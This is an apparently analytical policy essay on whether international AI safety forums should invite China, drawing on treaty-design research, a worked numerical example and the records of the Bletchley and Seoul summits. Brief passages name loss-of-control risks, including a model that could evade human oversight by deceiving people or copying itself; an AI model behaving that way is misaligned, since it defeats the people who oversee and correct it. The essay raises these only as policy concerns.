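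They also expect membership to be more restrictive where governments are unsure of one another's intentions. Demanding entry requirements help to sort applicants, because a state that plans to ignore the rules is less likely to make large concessions to join. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, makes applicants bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own. An invitation to sign a declaration that requires almost nothing doesn't sort states in this way, which is one reason why other governments learned so little about China's intentions from its support for the Bletchley text.

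In practice, clubs may not choose their members this way. *Who Joins the Club?*, from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, summarises research on admission to international organisations. It found that geopolitical alignment predicts membership better than economic policy or the quality of a country's government, and that allies get in faster and on easier terms. If AI clubs select members on the same basis, they will be groups of allies, some of whom may be no more willing than the rival to restrain their own companies.

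By contrast, Koremenos and colleagues expect wider membership where the main problem is how to divide the gains. Two rivals who each worry about the other getting ahead may reject a deal that would benefit both. With more states involved, no single comparison matters as much, and a state that does badly in one bargain can make up for it in another. This argument has some force for trade but less for frontier AI, where the United States and China have most of the computing power and would still compare themselves mainly with each other if twenty more governments joined.

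These conjectures conflict on whether to include China. Strong reasons to cheat and doubts about intentions favour leaving it out, while competition over relative gains favours a larger meeting. Koremenos and colleagues also mention that states left out might evade or undermine the rules, which is a practical reason to include them.

A body can also limit a reluctant member's influence by dropping the consensus rule. Koremenos and colleagues note that the European Union moved towards majority voting as it grew. In the invented example, four of the five states would vote for a depth of 6, and if the rival complied, the effect would be 6.0. But a state that can leave is unlikely to obey a vote on a technology it considers vital, and if it left, the effect would return to 4.2.

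### Outsiders, penalties and the order of joining

Environmental economists have studied what happens when states face no penalty for staying out of an agreement. Scott Barrett's 1994 model covers self-enforcing agreements, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, many states join when cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately, but only a few join when it would achieve much more. Outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without contributing, so the temptation to stay out is greatest where the agreement would do the most good.

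William Nordhaus's 2015 paper on climate clubs proposed a remedy in which members would commit to cutting emissions and put a tariff on imports from nonmembers. In his model, no stable coalition cut emissions by much without a penalty, but a small trade penalty produced a large coalition that cut them substantially. This kind of club excludes countries to make them want to join. If a penalty persuaded the rival in the invented example to accept a depth of 6, the effect would rise from 4.2 to 6.0.

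For AI, the penalty for staying out might be losing access to advanced chips or large markets, but it would only draw outsiders in if it ended when they joined. The United States restricts chip sales to China partly for military reasons, and if it would keep those restrictions whatever China signed, they give China no reason to sign. A large rival can also retaliate, and the penalty has to be severe enough to persuade it to join but not so severe that it prefers to build a separate supply.

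A club can also grow without penalties if its founders time each new admission well. The argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) favours starting with the states that most want to cooperate and admitting others later. The founders can set a demanding rule while they still agree, and later applicants must accept it or stay out. If every state joins at the start, the least willing can keep the rule weak.

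Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group making its first trade agreement has more varied preferences, which discourage deep commitments. They expect this trade-off to be absent from follow-up agreements. Their reasoning suggests that membership matters most for the first agreement.

The weakness of starting small is having to wait for others to join. The rival in the example will not join at a depth of 6 until something raises its limit, and until then nearly a third of the risk is outside the agreement. Starting small is also not the better choice in every model. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* compares broad, shallow and short-lived agreements with narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and finds that the broad ones leave countries better off. Its model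 concerns a public good that accumulates slowly, such as climate protection, so it is uncertain whether the result would hold in a field that changes as quickly as AI, though agreements that expire soon might suit such a field quite well.

### Letting members promise different things

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, challenged the idea that agreements with more members must be shallower. He showed that, for a broad class of problems, the trade-off follows from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If they can adopt different policies, a reluctant state can join with a weaker policy without weakening the others' policies.

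In the invented example, one agreement could bind the rival to a depth of 2 and the other four states to a depth of 6. The total effect would be 4.2 + 0.6 = 4.8, which is better than the result for either the club or the full group. If every state committed up to its own limit, the total would be 5.05.

Giving states different obligations takes more negotiation. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, compare a single agreement for all states with a set of separate deals. A single agreement wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to states that would find compliance easy and those that would find it hard. Separate deals can suit each state, but states have to negotiate each one. Five states have 10 possible pairs, and the 28 countries at Bletchley would have had 378. A single text with two or three levels of obligation would avoid most of that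 work.

A bigger difficulty is that the leader may refuse to do more than its rival. Suppose the leader will only match the rival's depth of 2, while the three smaller states still accept 6. The leader then contributes 1.0, the rival 0.6 and the other three together 1.2, for a total of 2.8. That is more than a common rule for all five would achieve, but well below the 4.2 that the club could achieve if the leader were willing to accept 6 without the rival. Gilligan's reply to the trade-off therefore works best where a state doesn't much mind carrying more of the burden than its competitor. Washington and Beijing probably don't feel this way about frontier AI.

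An agreement of the kind Gilligan describes would have to set out which parties take on which obligations. Flexible wording, like that of the Bletchley Declaration, does not do this.

### What environmental treaties suggest

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded whether each text had certain features and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. Their estimates compare treaties with and without each feature while holding the other features constant.

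| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| A secretariat of its own | 34% fewer |

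Specific targets were associated with fewer members, as the trade-off theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement were not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract more countries, and that help with the costs can persuade hesitant ones to join.

The findings about monitoring and enforcement are less encouraging than they look. The team recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and admitted that most of them may be too weak to deter anyone. We also can't read the 648 per cent as the effect of adding aid to an otherwise identical treaty because, as the team acknowledges, treaties that need both rich and poor countries are probably the most likely to offer aid.

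The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows a further problem with counting ratifications. The model predicted 64, and the protocol received 109. The team classed it as a treaty with specific targets, but the targets applied only to a listed group of countries. Many of the other countries therefore ratified it without accepting a numerical limit on their emissions. This could support Gilligan's point that unequal obligations allow wide membership. It also means that the count of 109 is a poor measure of how many states accepted a deep commitment.

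The study also cannot settle the question about invitations, because it covers only treaties that had already been negotiated. Governments may have weakened the text or dropped the hardest subjects before ratification. Bernauer and colleagues say that the trade-off may well exist at that earlier stage, which for AI is when hosts decide whether to invite China.

An agreement may have more or less effect than the depth of its text suggests. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, separates what members have agreed on paper from the extra trade that takes place between them. AI researchers have no equally convenient measure. They can compare the promises in two declarations fairly easily, but they would need to know how companies test and release models to see whether either changed anything.

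### When the least careful state decides the outcome

In the example so far, risk adds up, so each state's restraint removes part of the total. With a weakest-link risk, an agreement's effect is instead the lowest depth that any of the five states reaches, whatever that state's share. A flood wall similarly protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section, and building the rest higher adds no protection.

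If the rival does nothing extra, a club that excludes it now achieves 0, even though the club's members went to 6. The full group achieves 2. Giving states different obligations doesn't improve on 2, because the four states that go further only raise sections of the wall that were already high enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rival doing nothing while outside the club. Depth counts only what a state adds to its existing plans, so a rival with a depth of 0 might still have strict rules. It might also tighten them later in its own interest, perhaps after seeing how the club's tests work. If it reached a depth of 2 without an invitation, the club would also achieve 2, and inviting the rival would have gained nothing.

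The full group's result is also fragile. A breach by State E reduces the agreement's effect by 5 per cent when the states' risks add up, but reduces it from 2 to 0 when the least careful state decides the outcome. The five states would need to check one another closely, and a sixth state that acquired the technology could undo all their work. Weakest-link risk gives a government a strong reason to invite its rival, but it also makes the resulting agreement easier to break.

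It also matters why the weakest state is weak. If it lacks inspectors or expertise, the others can help, and the environmental treaties suggest that offers of help attract members. If it could do more but doesn't want to, training its officials won't raise its limit.

### When the leader won't act alone

The club's 4.2 depended on the leader accepting a depth of 6 even though the rival had promised nothing. If the leader instead fears losing its position and will accept only 1 while the rival is unbound, the club falls to 1 × 70% = 0.7 under a common rule. The full group still achieves 2.0, provided the rival's promise is enough to bring the leader up to 2. With these numbers, the club does better than the full group only if the leader would accept a depth of about 2.9 or more without the rival's promise.

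The three smaller states would also do better without the leader. They could agree on 6 among themselves, and although they produce only a fifth of the risk, the effect would be 1.2, compared with 0.7 when the leader joins them under a common rule. A reluctant member can weaken an exclusive forum as easily as an inclusive one, and allies may find it harder to leave out the leading AI power than to leave out China.

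### Which AI dangers fit which case

The original example is closest to harms that arise mostly where people use a system, such as unfair automated decisions and accidents with AI in hospitals or on roads. A club can reduce these harms among its own members whatever the rival does. The case for a club is even better than the figure of 4.2 indicates, because much of the remaining risk falls on the rival's own population.

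Publicly releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is much closer to a weakest-link risk, because anyone can then download it. Theft creates a similar problem if several companies hold equally dangerous models, since a thief can choose the worst protected one. Restraint by some developers can still help, though, because delaying the first release by a year gives other countries a year to prepare.

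A laboratory can reduce the risk of loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, even if other laboratories do nothing. This also resembles a weakest-link risk, because a single disaster could affect everyone, but the chances of a disaster at different laboratories partly add up. Suppose that two laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent, and it falls by almost half, to 10 per cent, if one laboratory removes its own risk entirely. That laboratory's effort would be nearly worthless only if a disaster at the other were almost certain.

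Measures that slow down development are the most likely to make the leader's choice depend on its rival's. Long delays before release, limits on the size of new models and a pause in training all give an unrestrained competitor time to catch up. Short tests before release slow the leader much less, which may be why ten countries could support them at Bletchley without China. A club might therefore agree on testing by itself but need the rival to join before it could agree on a pause.

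Some cooperation requires little restraint from its members. Allies can share details of how attackers get around a model's safeguards and keep the benefit to themselves, and a rival's absence does them little harm. A common format for reporting accidents is useful to everyone and gives nobody much reason to cheat, so more members usually make it better. A government could sensibly want China to join the reporting arrangement but not the one for sharing attack details, even if the same officials ran both.

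## The case for inviting a rival

Rishi Sunak defended his invitation to China by saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Written out in full, the argument for inviting a rival has four premises:

1. The rival builds, or will soon build, AI that could do serious harm.
2. That harm would cross borders.
3. Taking part in a forum makes the rival more likely to restrain itself or to share warnings.
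4. No cheaper channel would have the same effect.

If all four premises hold, leaving the rival out makes everyone less safe, unless its presence does harm that outweighs the gain. The third premise matters most, because the danger of Chinese AI is a reason to invite China only if attending would change how China acts.

### Can China build dangerous AI?

There is little doubt that China can build some of the world's most advanced AI, or soon will. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the two countries as the builders of the world's most advanced AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that Chinese models were globally competitive after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

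A model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A Chinese model a year behind those models would have reached the same level during 2026.

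A rival's models may also have weaker safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. This is one evaluation of one model, and weaker refusals matter only if the model can provide information that an attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere.

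### Does the harm cross borders?

Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so anyone can download the numbers that make these models work and run them on their own computers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain why this makes harm hard to contain. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu.

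A company that has released a model's weights cannot watch for abuse, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model, all of which it could do if it only sold access. Attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copies, which nobody can recall.

Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced attackers are the main concern. They also omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, but both points seem reasonable.

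Harm can also spread through trade. The Tech Policy Press article cites the argument that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would disrupt the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did.

Other harms fall mostly within one country. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led body, includes effects on employment and education among its main categories of risk, and each government can handle much of that alone. An earlier report, World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), argues that AI's risks inherently cross borders, but it also cites European records of 11,079 cyber incidents in a year, of which only 322 affected more than one EU country. That share, under 3 per cent, understates the cross-border problem because an attack on one country can come from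 another.

By this argument, a host has good reason to invite China to a forum on biological weapons or cyberattacks, but much less reason to invite it to one on jobs or schools.

### How an invitation could lead to restraint

Joining a forum might change a rival's behaviour in several ways. Its officials may learn that a danger is greater than they had thought. Experts who already worry about that danger may gain influence at home, because their government needs them to represent it abroad. A government or company that makes a public promise may fear the embarrassment of breaking it. And officials who know their foreign counterparts can reach them quickly when something goes wrong.

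Any benefit from inviting China depends on decisions that Chinese leaders and companies make at home. Sheehan argues that the United States and China will each act on AI safety out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If he is right, an invitation can help only by changing what Chinese leaders think their interests are, or whom they listen to.

### Shared knowledge: the International AI Safety Report

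The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give themselves a common account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments. The panel could only comment, and the writers had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations.

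This design avoids the main problem with the consensus rule. China can nominate an expert, and that expert can object to a sentence, but neither can remove it. The drawback is that governments can ignore the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of those that supported it.

The interim edition involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. The United States also backed the first full edition. For the second, 29 countries nominated experts, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The 29 included China, whose invitation to Bletchley had caused argument, but not the United States, Britain's closest ally. Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to back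 the report.

Chinese scientists had more than a nominal role. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, were senior advisers to the interim and 2026 editions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

Chinese work on AI safety now uses much of the same vocabulary. Tse and colleagues draw on the 2026 edition to describe AI's benefits and risks. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report, whose contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic risks. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that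 companies have become more careful.

Chinese scientists knew of these dangers before the Bletchley summit. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces their concern to about 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, who led a major AI laboratory and had once briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that AI able to improve itself would end in catastrophe by default. The same year, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control. President Xi Jinping adopted that principle in October 2023, shortly before the summit. At most, Bletchley and the scientific report spread and refined ideas that influential people in China already held.

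### Standing for China's safety advocates

The best evidence that China's participation mattered comes from Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media and Communist Party documents. They conclude that Bletchley and a statement on extinction risk that leading scientists signed earlier in 2023 "legitimized" AI safety as a possible priority for Chinese policy, though one ranked below economic growth.

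After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, some Chinese experts wanted one too. In July 2024 Yao and Zhang publicly argued for a Chinese institute that could join the growing international network, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. That month the Communist Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, in a policy document issued about once every five years. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, and its backers described it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Two months later, an official account of a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and proposed systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

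CnAISDA appears to have little capacity of its own. When Singer and colleagues examined it in 2025, it had no apparent dedicated staff or budget, whereas the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. It did not test models itself, although some of its member institutions did. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat. Its name also changes with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

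Supporters of exclusive forums can also point to the association's origins. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the network of institutes initially left China out, and that China positioned CnAISDA to join it. If so, exclusion was part of the reason China built the association. Bletchley may have made AI safety respectable in Beijing, and the closed network may then have given officials a reason to act. No one can be sure which mattered more without access to the officials who decided.

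### Public promises and working contacts

The threat of embarrassment seems to have had little effect on Chinese companies. The safety commitments that developers first made at the Seoul summit required each signatory to publish a safety framework. Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed them, but none had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The paper also reports that eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had failed to publish. If those eight include the three Chinese companies, 12 of the other 17 had complied. Three companies are too few to support a general conclusion, and two of them signed later than most.

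Seoul did influence Chinese industry by another route. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that these commitments closely mirror the Seoul text. Companies renewed them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them.

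In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published the open-weight framework described above, after workshops in Paris and Shanghai. It proposes thresholds for unacceptable risk and more cautious testing before release. It is guidance for developers in general, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than a decision by Z.AI about one of its own models would be.

Singapore has also worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. Washington and Beijing have discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents. But a government can pass on a warning only if someone has reported the problem to it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and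 sharing near misses. Most governments would need better domestic reporting before they could send useful warnings to other countries.

### What taking part can take credit for

The table sets out the main Chinese steps, with the evidence that international participation contributed and the most likely alternative explanation.

| Step | Link to taking part | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Official calls for human control of AI, 2021 and 2023 | None to Bletchley, which came later | Scientists' own work; the arrival of ChatGPT |
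| Party call for AI safety oversight, 2024 | Safety advocates had gained standing | China already regulated AI closely |
| CnAISDA, 2025 | Experts wanted a counterpart to the British and American institutes | Exclusion from the institutes' network |
| Domestic company commitments | Closely mirror the Seoul text | The industry ministry's guidance |
| Open-weight framework, 2026 | Draws on the international report and workshops | Developers' interest in defending open release |

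The case that the international meetings influenced China is strongest for CnAISDA and the domestic commitments, because people or texts connect them to those meetings. The case is weak for the Party's call for oversight. That call came after Bletchley, but China's earlier regulatory habits could explain it just as well.

None of these steps shows a Chinese developer holding back a dangerous model or Beijing warning another government about one. So there is fair evidence that taking part changed who speaks about AI safety in China and how, but not that it changed what companies release. It could still affect releases, since new institutions often take years to affect policy.

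The American record is a reason for caution. The United States signed the same declaration, founded an institute and chaired the international network, but President Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. If membership constrained the United States so little, hosts probably shouldn't expect it to constrain China much.

### Could a cheaper channel do the same?

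Scientists can talk to each other without a government invitation. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023, with Yao as one of the main conveners. At the first meeting, held before Bletchley, participants called for coordinated global action. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that AI development should not cross. Participants at a later meeting in Venice recommended research on how countries could verify each other's claims about AI.

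Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, and his company signed the Seoul commitments two months later. The dialogue may have helped bring this about, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

American and Chinese researchers also collaborate on ordinary research. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. A government can also help a rival without a forum. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it would also be safer if Moscow had them. Sheehan pointed out in 2024 that AI safety has no equivalent device to share.

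The fourth premise therefore looks false when the goal is spreading knowledge, because unofficial channels can do that well and at little political risk. They are less useful for anything that needs a government's authority. A professor can't promise that a state will report an accident, or nominate an official expert for it. Sheehan therefore suggests unofficial dialogues for the less sensitive subjects and official talks for the rest.

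The United States and China can hold official talks alone, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes mistrust and immature institutions on both sides. Beijing announced the two countries' AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. When the two governments can't organise a meeting themselves, a summit hosted by a third country may be the easiest way to bring their officials together.

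### Signatures and respectability

Critics of inviting China say the country gives up nothing by signing. They are largely right about the Bletchley Declaration. Sheehan observed in 2024 that signing it helped Beijing keep its place in international discussions, whether or not its leaders shared the concerns.

But governments don't sign everything. Digital Pakistan's *US and China Reject AI Warfare Rules at Summit* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain supported a nonbinding set of principles. The United States and China both declined, presumably because each saw some disadvantage in signing. A signature is better evidence of a government's intentions when the text is more demanding, and a refusal can be informative too.

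Another worry is that China's attendance makes its approach to AI look respectable. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China wants international rules to reflect its preference for state control, and that its UN diplomacy helps legitimise that preference. He also finds that developing countries have not fully accepted China's vision, even when they use Chinese products or attend Chinese training.

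Basu attributes China's confidence to its growing AI capabilities, the appeal of its development agenda and the American retreat from international bodies. None of these depends on an invitation from a Western host. China can also seek respectability at its own meetings, so keeping it out of one summit would deny it little. The objection to inviting China is stronger when the subject is surveillance or censorship, because its presence could suggest that other governments accept its practices.

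### Which topics rivals can work on safely

The most serious objection is that Chinese delegates could learn something that makes Chinese AI more powerful or Western systems easier to attack. How likely this is depends on the topic. Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers of working with a rival on technical AI safety:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than its partner.
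- It might reveal other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then applied these to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
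| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A jointly run computing cluster | A partner could misuse the computers or tamper with them | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities can also improve it | Harder |

Verification looks safer because the parties can limit themselves to checking claims they have already made. They could also develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to look for back doors. Protocols also look safer because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Even in the two harder areas, rivals could do some safer work without discussing weapons, such as sharing general testing software or working on tests for false and biased content.

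These judgements rest on reasoning about each area and on a few historical examples. Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how often cooperation leaks secrets, and they left the benefits of each area for later research. Leaving out the benefits matters because the safest topics may not be the most useful. Sheehan considers ways of testing for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could share, but they fall in one of the harder areas.

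Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, and a small gain in the wrong capability could matter a great deal. Where officials can't estimate the balance, he suggests they discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the technical details. That would also be a reasonable limit for a summit that includes China.

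### Could China weaken the text?

Under a consensus rule, China could weaken an agreement, but it would probably not do so on every subject. In its launch document, CnAISDA called for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. Both go further than what governments agreed at Bletchley. The association doesn't speak for the Chinese state, but it is unlikely to have proposed something that Beijing strongly opposed.

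China would be more likely to resist limits on open-weight models, which are a strength of its industry. When Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA, she defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Yet Tse and colleagues accept that developers should act on warning signs earlier when they plan to release a model's weights, because a release can't be undone. A forum that included China might therefore agree on stricter testing before open release, even if it could never agree on a ban.

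## The case for meeting only with allies

A government that prefers to meet without China needs to believe roughly the following:

1. Allies share enough aims to agree on demanding measures.
2. They can exchange sensitive test results.
3. They hold enough of frontier AI for their agreement to matter.
4. Other countries will adopt their rules later.

If all of this is true, allies can write a strong agreement now and widen it later, and China's absence is only a temporary problem. If other countries never adopt the rules, the agreement stays narrow, which matters most for weakest-link risks. Groups of allies have worked on AI since 2020, so there is now some evidence on each point.

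### What allies have agreed on

A group of mostly advanced economies founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Guey and colleagues note that its founding text ties AI to human rights and "shared democratic values". In New Delhi in December 2023, its members signed a declaration on AI safety regulation, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, but they imposed no requirements on developers. In 2024 they merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI.

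The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 is more specific. It asks companies to look for risks before and after they release a model, and to publish what the model can and can't do. Companies follow it voluntarily. In May 2026 the G7 updated the framework companies use to report their progress, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

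Both groups agreed on principles without much trouble, but neither tried to set binding rules, so we can't infer much from them about whether allies can agree on demanding measures.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a harder test of meeting only with allies because it is a binding treaty. Russia had left the organisation in 2022 and China took no part in the drafting, so the negotiators were about as friendly a group as a large AI treaty is likely to attract. They still disagreed about how far the treaty should cover private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI.

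The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The convention does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security.

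The United States was the main government seeking this leeway on companies. According to press reports from the last months of the talks, American negotiators tried to limit the treaty to public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well. The choice each party now has looks like a compromise. It is harder to establish which other governments sided with Washington, because the most sensitive talks were private.

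The least willing participant was therefore an ally, and keeping China out could not solve that problem. The Europeans might have written a stricter treaty alone, but it would not have covered the country where most frontier developers are based. It would also have added little inside the EU, whose AI Act already binds companies directly. Even the EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because technical standards were unfinished and partly because European governments were worried about competitiveness. That worry would exist in any club whose members compete with outsiders.

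### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders, ministers and companies reached separate agreements there, and China's role differed in each.

| Agreement | Who agreed | China's part | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Outside the session | Closer work between AI safety institutes |
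| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Joined the talks, did not sign | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Zhipu signed | Safety frameworks, and no release if a company can't reduce the risks enough |

The leaders' session brought together the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains both the leaders' and the ministers' texts. The leaders promised to protect "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the ministers' statement.

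In the annex, the leaders listed ways their safety institutes might cooperate, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. The wording does not commit anyone to any of these steps. But the leaders also said they aimed to form an international network "among key partners", and the institutes launched one six months later. This was quick progress for a group that had first met the previous November.

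China attended the ministers' meeting on the second day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and company representatives came in person and that China joined the discussions on safety. China is not on the list of signatories, and The Independent reported that it did not sign. Mint later wrote that China had "declined", which suggests a deliberate refusal, but neither newspaper gives a reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list, so a country's absence does not necessarily mean it objected.

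The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration had by agreeing to help identify the point at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

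The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries. At Bletchley only the smaller group had accepted such a role. By May 2024, 17 more countries had done so, including India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that outsiders will sometimes adopt what an allied group writes first. However, most of the 17 had no frontier developer to supervise, so agreeing required little of them, and China, which had several, did not sign.

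Seoul also gives a reason to doubt that allies need to exclude rivals from their talks. China took part in the ministers' talks, and 27 governments still agreed on more than the whole group had at Bletchley. They could go ahead without China because the text did not need every participant's consent. Nobody outside the talks can rule out that China softened the wording before deciding not to sign. But it would be hard to blame China for the Paris summit's failure to adopt shared thresholds, because China had never promised any.

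The companies made the most demanding promises of the summit. They agreed to publish frameworks for measuring and managing severe risks by the French summit. According to the UK government, leading companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, committed in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each company would decide for itself what counted as too risky.

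Zhipu, a Chinese company, accepted a stricter commitment than the ministers had, while its government signed nothing. This suggests that countries outside an alliance need not be an obstacle to agreeing on demanding measures. But Zhipu failed to publish its framework on time, which supports those who expect China to sign promises and then ignore them.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is the Seoul leaders' group plus Kenya, but without Germany and Italy, which the EU partly represents. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Guey and colleagues compared 15 bodies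 and scored the network lowest for breadth.

If allies can share sensitive test results, this is where they would be likely to do it. The members have published three joint tests.

| Published | Led by | What they tested | United States listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One open model on three public tests | Yes |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | No |
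| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | AI agents, for fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | No |

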